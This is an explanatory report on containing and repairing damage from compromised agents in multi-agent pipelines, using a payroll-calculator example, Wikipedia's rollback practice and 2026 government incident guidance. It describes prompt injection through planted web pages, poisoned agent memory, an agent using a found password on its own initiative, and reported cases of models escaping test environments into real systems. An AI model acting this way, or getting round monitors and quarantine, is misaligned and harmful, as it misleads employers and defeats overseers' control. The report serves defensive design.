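A firm can also limit connections before anything goes wrong. If 12 agents can all message one another, a bad one can reach the other 11 directly. If the firm divides them into three teams of four with no direct links between teams, a bad agent can directly reach only the three others on its team. That protection largely disappears if every team writes to the same notes file.

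### How sure a moderator has to be

A firm seldom knows for certain that an agent is bad, so it has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the agent is bad, C the cost of isolating a good agent, and H the harm from leaving a bad one in place. The expected cost of isolating the agent is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of leaving it alone is p × H. Isolation is the better choice when

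p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose that isolating an honest researcher would mean a loss of 5 units of work for the firm, and leaving a hijacked one connected would mean a loss of 50. The threshold for isolation is then 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%. If the firm thinks there is a 20% chance of a hijacking, the expected loss is 0.8 × 5 = 4 from isolating the researcher and 0.2 × 50 = 10 from doing nothing, so the firm should isolate the researcher even though it is probably honest.

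| Cost of isolating a good agent | Threshold if a bad one does 50 units of harm | Threshold if a bad one does 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 28.6% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 9.1% |

The rule assumes that isolation prevents all the harm. If the agent has already done half of it, isolation can prevent only 25 of the 50 units, and the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 30, or about 17%. The firm will also rarely know H exactly. With C at 5, the threshold is 20% if H is 20 and 2.4% if H is 200. An agent that can publish to the website can do more harm than one that only formats notes, so the firm should isolate it on weaker evidence.

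Reversibility lowers C, since a mistake then causes some delay instead of the permanent loss of an agent and its memory. This makes even a weak detector useful. In the earlier example of 100,000 agents, a detector flagged 95 bad agents and 1,998 good ones. If isolating a good agent does 5 units of harm, isolating every flagged agent would do 9,990 units of harm to prevent 4,750. If a short pause does only 1 unit of harm and works just as well, the total falls to 1,998, and pausing every flagged agent is worthwhile.

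A reversible measure can do a lot of harm if nobody reverses it promptly. Suppose that quarantining a good agent does 1 unit of harm an hour and that a bad agent left running would do 50 units in total. If the investigation takes two hours, like the median German Wikipedia review, quarantine is worthwhile when the probability that the agent is bad exceeds 2 ÷ 52, or about 4%. If it takes 13 days, as on the Russian Wikipedia, quarantining a good agent does 312 units of harm and the threshold rises to 86%. A sensible orchestrator would pause an agent briefly on weak evidence and require much better evidence to extend the pause.

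The firm also has to decide when to end a quarantine. When Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, administrators told its moderators that the forum would have to show a sustained reduction in misogyny. Good behaviour is weaker evidence from an agent than from a forum, because a hijacked agent may behave well until its access is restored. The firm should instead find the cause, remove it and test the agent on the same inputs before reconnecting it.

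### When nobody else can do the job

Isolating an agent does far more harm if no other agent can do its work. Only the publisher in the payroll pipeline has the website password, so suspending it stops every update. If that would do 40 units of harm, the threshold for suspending the publisher rises from 9% to 40 ÷ 90, or 44%. The firm would then be right to leave a fairly suspicious publisher in place if its only other choice were to suspend it.

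There are usually other options. For example, a person could inspect each of the publisher's changes before it reaches the website. Suppose these checks cost 4 units and prevent 80% of the harm, and there is a 30% chance that the publisher is bad.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the publisher alone | 0.3 × 50 = 15 |
| Isolate it | 0.7 × 40 = 28 |
| Check every change | 4 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 50 = 7 |

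Checking is the best choice here, but it works only if something outside the publisher's control holds each change until the person approves it. Otherwise, the publisher could bypass the check and would be no safer than before.

Keeping a spare publisher ready would make isolation less disruptive. The spare needs its own password and should preferably run on a different model, so that one attack is less likely to work on both.

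Isolating a reviewer removes a safeguard as well as a worker. If the pipeline kept publishing without its reviewer, an attacker could get bad code published just by making the reviewer look suspicious. Publishing should stop whenever the reviewer is in quarantine, unless a person or another reviewer takes over. This makes isolating the reviewer more disruptive, which is a good reason to have more than one.

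### Separating agents from the start

A firm can also build a pipeline whose agents have little direct contact to begin with. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a separate virtual machine with no internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway that passed requests to the language model, the code repository and a shared database. Every agent had its own branch of the code and had to ask to merge its work into the main version, where a grader checked the proofs. A classifier examined each command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

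Separate machines also kept the agents from using up one another's resources. Anthropic first tried putting teams on a single machine, but more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

This design would make quarantine simple. If the gateway stopped serving one agent, that agent would lose the repository, the database and the language model it runs on at once. The others could keep working, though somebody would have to hold the quarantined agent's unmerged proofs and reassign its task. But an attacker who controlled the gateway could cut off any agent or tamper with what it received.

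The agents were not fully isolated, because they needed to cooperate. They used the shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, so a false entry could have misled any of the 1,000 agents. The proof was well protected because a computer could check every step. A misleading note could waste time but could not make a false step valid. Most pipelines have no such check on their final output. The experiment also tested whether a large team could do the work, not whether it could withstand a hijacked member.

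Isolation failed in several AI evaluations in 2026, including incidents that Anderson describes, so a firm should test its barriers before relying on them. The firm can also restrict any channel its agents must share. In a shared database, it could let each agent edit only its own entries and read only those related to its task. A false entry could still mislead the agents that read it, but a compromised agent could no longer rewrite the other agents' entries.

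## Undoing what the agent has already done

Quarantine stops the payroll researcher from filing more false notes, but the notes it has already filed remain, along with any work other agents have based on them. Someone has to find and correct this material, and Wikipedia's editors have had a lot of practice at this.

### How Wikipedia repairs damage

Wikipedia can let strangers edit partly because it keeps every earlier version of every page. A vandal may spend ten minutes defacing an article, and an editor can restore the previous version with a click or two. Restoring shared state to how it was before a harmful change is called rollback. It takes less effort than the vandalism did, so a persistent vandal mostly wastes their own time.

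Damage still has to be detected before it can be undone. On Wikipedia, a neural-network program called ClueBot NG looks for edits that resemble vandalism and reverts them. It averaged 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day from 2010 to early 2013, according to an analysis on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers track their work.

In the first half of 2011 the bot went down four times, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks*. During the outages, damaging edits lasted almost twice as long before human editors reverted them. Editors at first reverted a smaller share of these edits than when the bot was running, but they eventually reverted the rest.

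That is fairly reassuring about how complete the repair was, although a study of reverts can't count damage that nobody noticed. The delay would matter more in a pipeline, where agents keep building on what they read. In the earlier example of a spreading fault, removal after half an hour kept R at 0.5. Doubling the delay to an hour would raise R to 1, at which point the fault can persist.

ClueBot NG also reverts some good edits. In November 2010, after a complaint about this on Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one of the developers put its false positive rate at 0.25%, which people had generally accepted in exchange for removing over half of all vandalism. At those rates, if 500 out of 10,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would correctly revert at least 250 edits and wrongly revert about 24. These mistakes are tolerable on Wikipedia because anyone can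 undo a revert as easily as an edit, although such rejections also helped to drive newcomers away.

### What deleting a false note misses

Suppose the correct tax rate is 20%, and a planted web page leads the researcher to file a note giving it as 12%. The coder changes the calculator to match and summarises the note in its description of the change. The reviewer cites that description when it approves the calculator, and saves the rate in its own memory. The publisher puts the calculator on the website. An hour later somebody spots the false note and deletes it.

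| Item | Made by | Based on | After the note is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note giving the rate as 12% | Researcher | The planted web page | Deleted |
| Changed program and its description | Coder | The note | Still use 12% |
| Approval and saved memory | Reviewer | The coder's description | Still treat 12% as checked |
| Calculator on the website | Publisher | The approval | Still shows 12% |
| An employer's payroll | The employer | The calculator | Withholds too little tax |

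Deleting the note removed one of the five items. An employer that used the calculator to pay 50 people 3,000 each would withhold 360 per person instead of 600, a shortfall of 12,000 for the month. Restoring an old file can't recover that money.

Deleting the note may even make the error harder to find. The coder's description becomes the oldest surviving source for the 12% figure, and the reviewer's approval looks like independent support for it. If next month's researcher reads both, it may file the same false rate again, with two apparent sources. The firm should instead move the withdrawn note to an archive that investigators can read and agents can't. That keeps the text out of the agents' context but preserves the evidence that the description and the approval came from it.

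### Tracing everything that came from it

The simplest complete repair is to restore the whole store to a version from before the false note. The firm only has to keep old versions, but it also loses good work. If the agents have added 40 entries since the false note and three of them came from it, a full rollback deletes 37 good entries to remove three bad ones.

A selective rollback removes only the three bad entries, if the firm can identify them. Suppose redoing a good entry takes 1 unit of work, and overlooking a bad one does harm equal to 50 units of work. A full rollback means redoing 37 good entries, which takes 37 units. If there is a 20% chance that the firm's records miss one bad entry, the expected harm is 0.2 × 50 = 10 units, so the selective rollback is better. If a missed entry would do 500 units of harm, the expected harm rises to 100 units and the firm should do a full rollback.

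To find the bad entries, the firm needs provenance for each one, including what the agent drew on, which is difficult to record. If the coder lists its own sources, it may leave out something that influenced it, since models don't reliably identify their influences. The orchestrator could instead record everything the coder read, but agents often read the whole notes file before each task. Every later entry would then count as possibly derived from the false note, and the selective rollback would remove nearly as much as the full one.

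A firm can use both records. It first removes the entries that cite the false note, directly or through another entry. For entries written by agents that read the note without citing it, the firm can run the agent again without the note and see whether the result changes. Yang and colleagues recommend a test of this kind, because a record that one event depended on another does not prove that the earlier event caused the harm. A model may answer differently on a second run even if the note is still there, so one changed result isn't conclusive, and the firm may need several runs for an important entry.

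Few researchers have kept the records this would require. Of the 44 evaluations of multi-agent security that Yang and colleagues audited, 20 examined full traces of what the agents did. Only one of those, Agent-BOM, reported an explicit dependency graph. An ordinary trace may show that one agent received bad information, another updated its memory and a third used a tool, without showing whether these events were related.

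Some proposed systems attach a tracking label to data and carry it over to anything derived from that data. Others pass every message and tool call through a checkpoint that enforces rules about where information may go, but the checkpoints protect only what passes through them. A false claim is also harder to track when an agent rewrites it in its own words instead of copying it, and agents rewrite things constantly.

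Yang and colleagues conclude that recovery is one of the main weaknesses of current defences, and that researchers evaluate it less directly than prevention or containment. They describe four jobs: find the descendants of the harmful input, revoke any authority that came with it, repair the stored state, and verify that the system is sound again. In the payroll example, revoking authority includes cancelling the reviewer's approval, which the publisher could otherwise use to publish the same program again. The firm can use its sample salaries to verify the system.

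### Poisoned memory

Many agents save notes for later use, such as which websites have proved reliable. An attacker who adds a false memory to these notes can influence runs that begin long after the web page it came from has disappeared. Jing and colleagues describe this kind of persistence as the strongest recent trend in attacks that arrive through a user's input. They cite several studies in which the influence outlasted the conversation that introduced it. In another attack they cite, Trojan Hippo, the attacker later uses poisoned memory to extract information or control the system.

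Restarting the agent doesn't help if it reloads the same memory. Erasing the memory removes the false entries, but also everything useful the agent has learned. Restoring an earlier copy is a reasonable compromise, but the firm has to know when the attack began. If the firm keeps daily copies for 30 days and the false entries have been there for 45, every copy contains them.

If the firm has recorded the source of each memory, it can remove everything that came from the planted page, whatever its date. A cruder but quicker option would be to remove every memory based on outside web pages and keep those based on official notices. The firm should probably also remove memories with no recorded source, at least for an agent whose mistakes reach the public.

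Jing and colleagues warn that rollback becomes much harder with several agents, because they may share memories or pass them on. Suppose the researcher started a helper last week and gave it a copy of its memory. Cleaning the researcher's memory doesn't change the helper's copy, and the helper may pass the false rate back. Keeping memories separate limits this, but agents then learn less from one another, and the firm may pay for the same research twice.

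Jing and colleagues note that bad material can also enter a model through further training. A firm that trains its models on old transcripts should leave out those affected by the attack, because deleting a transcript later will not remove what a model has already learned from it.

### Actions that cannot be reversed

Nearly everything a vandal can do to a Wikipedia article can be reversed, because the site keeps old versions. Agents can also take actions that saved versions do little to undo, such as sending emails, paying invoices and permanently deleting records. The alternative is to make the agent wait before it takes these actions.

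A hold places the action in a queue where somebody can still cancel it. Without checks during the wait, it only delays the harm. Suppose the payroll firm's checks find half of the remaining false entries every hour. Holding each publication for one hour would then catch 50% of the false entries, three hours would catch 87.5%, and six hours 98.4%. Each additional hour catches fewer false entries than the one before but delays honest work just as much.

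The firm only has to hold actions that it can't undo. The coder's changes can go into the program at once if the firm can restore the old version, and only publication has to wait. Some irreversible actions also have a reversible substitute. For example, instead of sending an email, an agent can draft it for a person to send, and instead of deleting a record, it can move the record to a folder that the firm empties once a month.

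Governments have started to recommend this order of priorities. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. The guidance, as quoted in a TinyFish newsletter, advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains until security practices and standards mature. The payroll firm would therefore accept a slower calculator to get one it can correct.

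### The ten practices for rogue agents

More detailed advice followed in October, after a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got out of their test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST (the US standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new preferred term for AI, so the document is about existing agents.

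| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and protect them from interference. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down the unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
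| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Several of the preparations would make later repair easier. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that an organisation can discard a machine after a task instead of searching it for anything the agent left behind. They also recommend mapping where an agent could leave something that outlasts its run, and which channels agents could use to communicate without permission. Organisations should run drills that include recovery and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often.

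The recovery stage has only one practice, which concerns containment, and none of the ten headings mentions restoring what an agent changed. The agencies list clean recovery baselines among the established security measures they build on, and a payroll firm could use one to restore its files. But restoring a baseline rolls back everything, so it doesn't help the firm separate three bad entries from 37 good ones.

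The agencies also define incidents narrowly, as significant "uninstructed actions" that break an operator's controls. They count an action as instructed if an attacker directed it, for example through prompt injection. The definition would therefore exclude a researcher hijacked by a web page, as well as one that misread a table, but include one that found the publisher's password and decided by itself to use it. That last case is the pressing one for organisations that train and test powerful agents, for which the guidance was mainly written, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to firms that deploy such agents.

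CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the agencies want executives to take a more personal part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. The agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies had come to do almost exactly that, because there was too much data for people to read. Wikipedia had volunteers who could take over ClueBot NG's work when it failed, but a company whose people can't keep up with the logs has no one to take over in the same way.

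### Damage outside the firm

Ariel Parnes's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), a December opinion piece, criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The complaint has some force because the practices are voluntary and addressed to the organisations that run the agents, although the agencies do recommend coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. A victim may have some of the evidence, such as the time of a break-in, while the rest is in the logs of a company that is reluctant to publish them.

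*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, divides deployments into three tiers that help clarify who can carry out a repair. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can control the whole. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Which controls are available, and who can use them, depends on the tier.

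The payroll firm can roll back changes inside its own pipeline without asking anyone, by restoring files, clearing memories and cancelling approvals. If a partner's agent has copied the 12% rate, the firm can only ask the partner to remove it. The two should therefore agree beforehand how to send a withdrawal notice and how quickly the recipient must act on it. The notice should identify the false entry, give the correct rate and state when the error was live, so that the partner can search its own records.

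On the open internet, the firm may not know whom to notify. It can post a correction beside the calculator, but an employer that used it once and left no address probably won't learn of the mistake until the tax office points it out.
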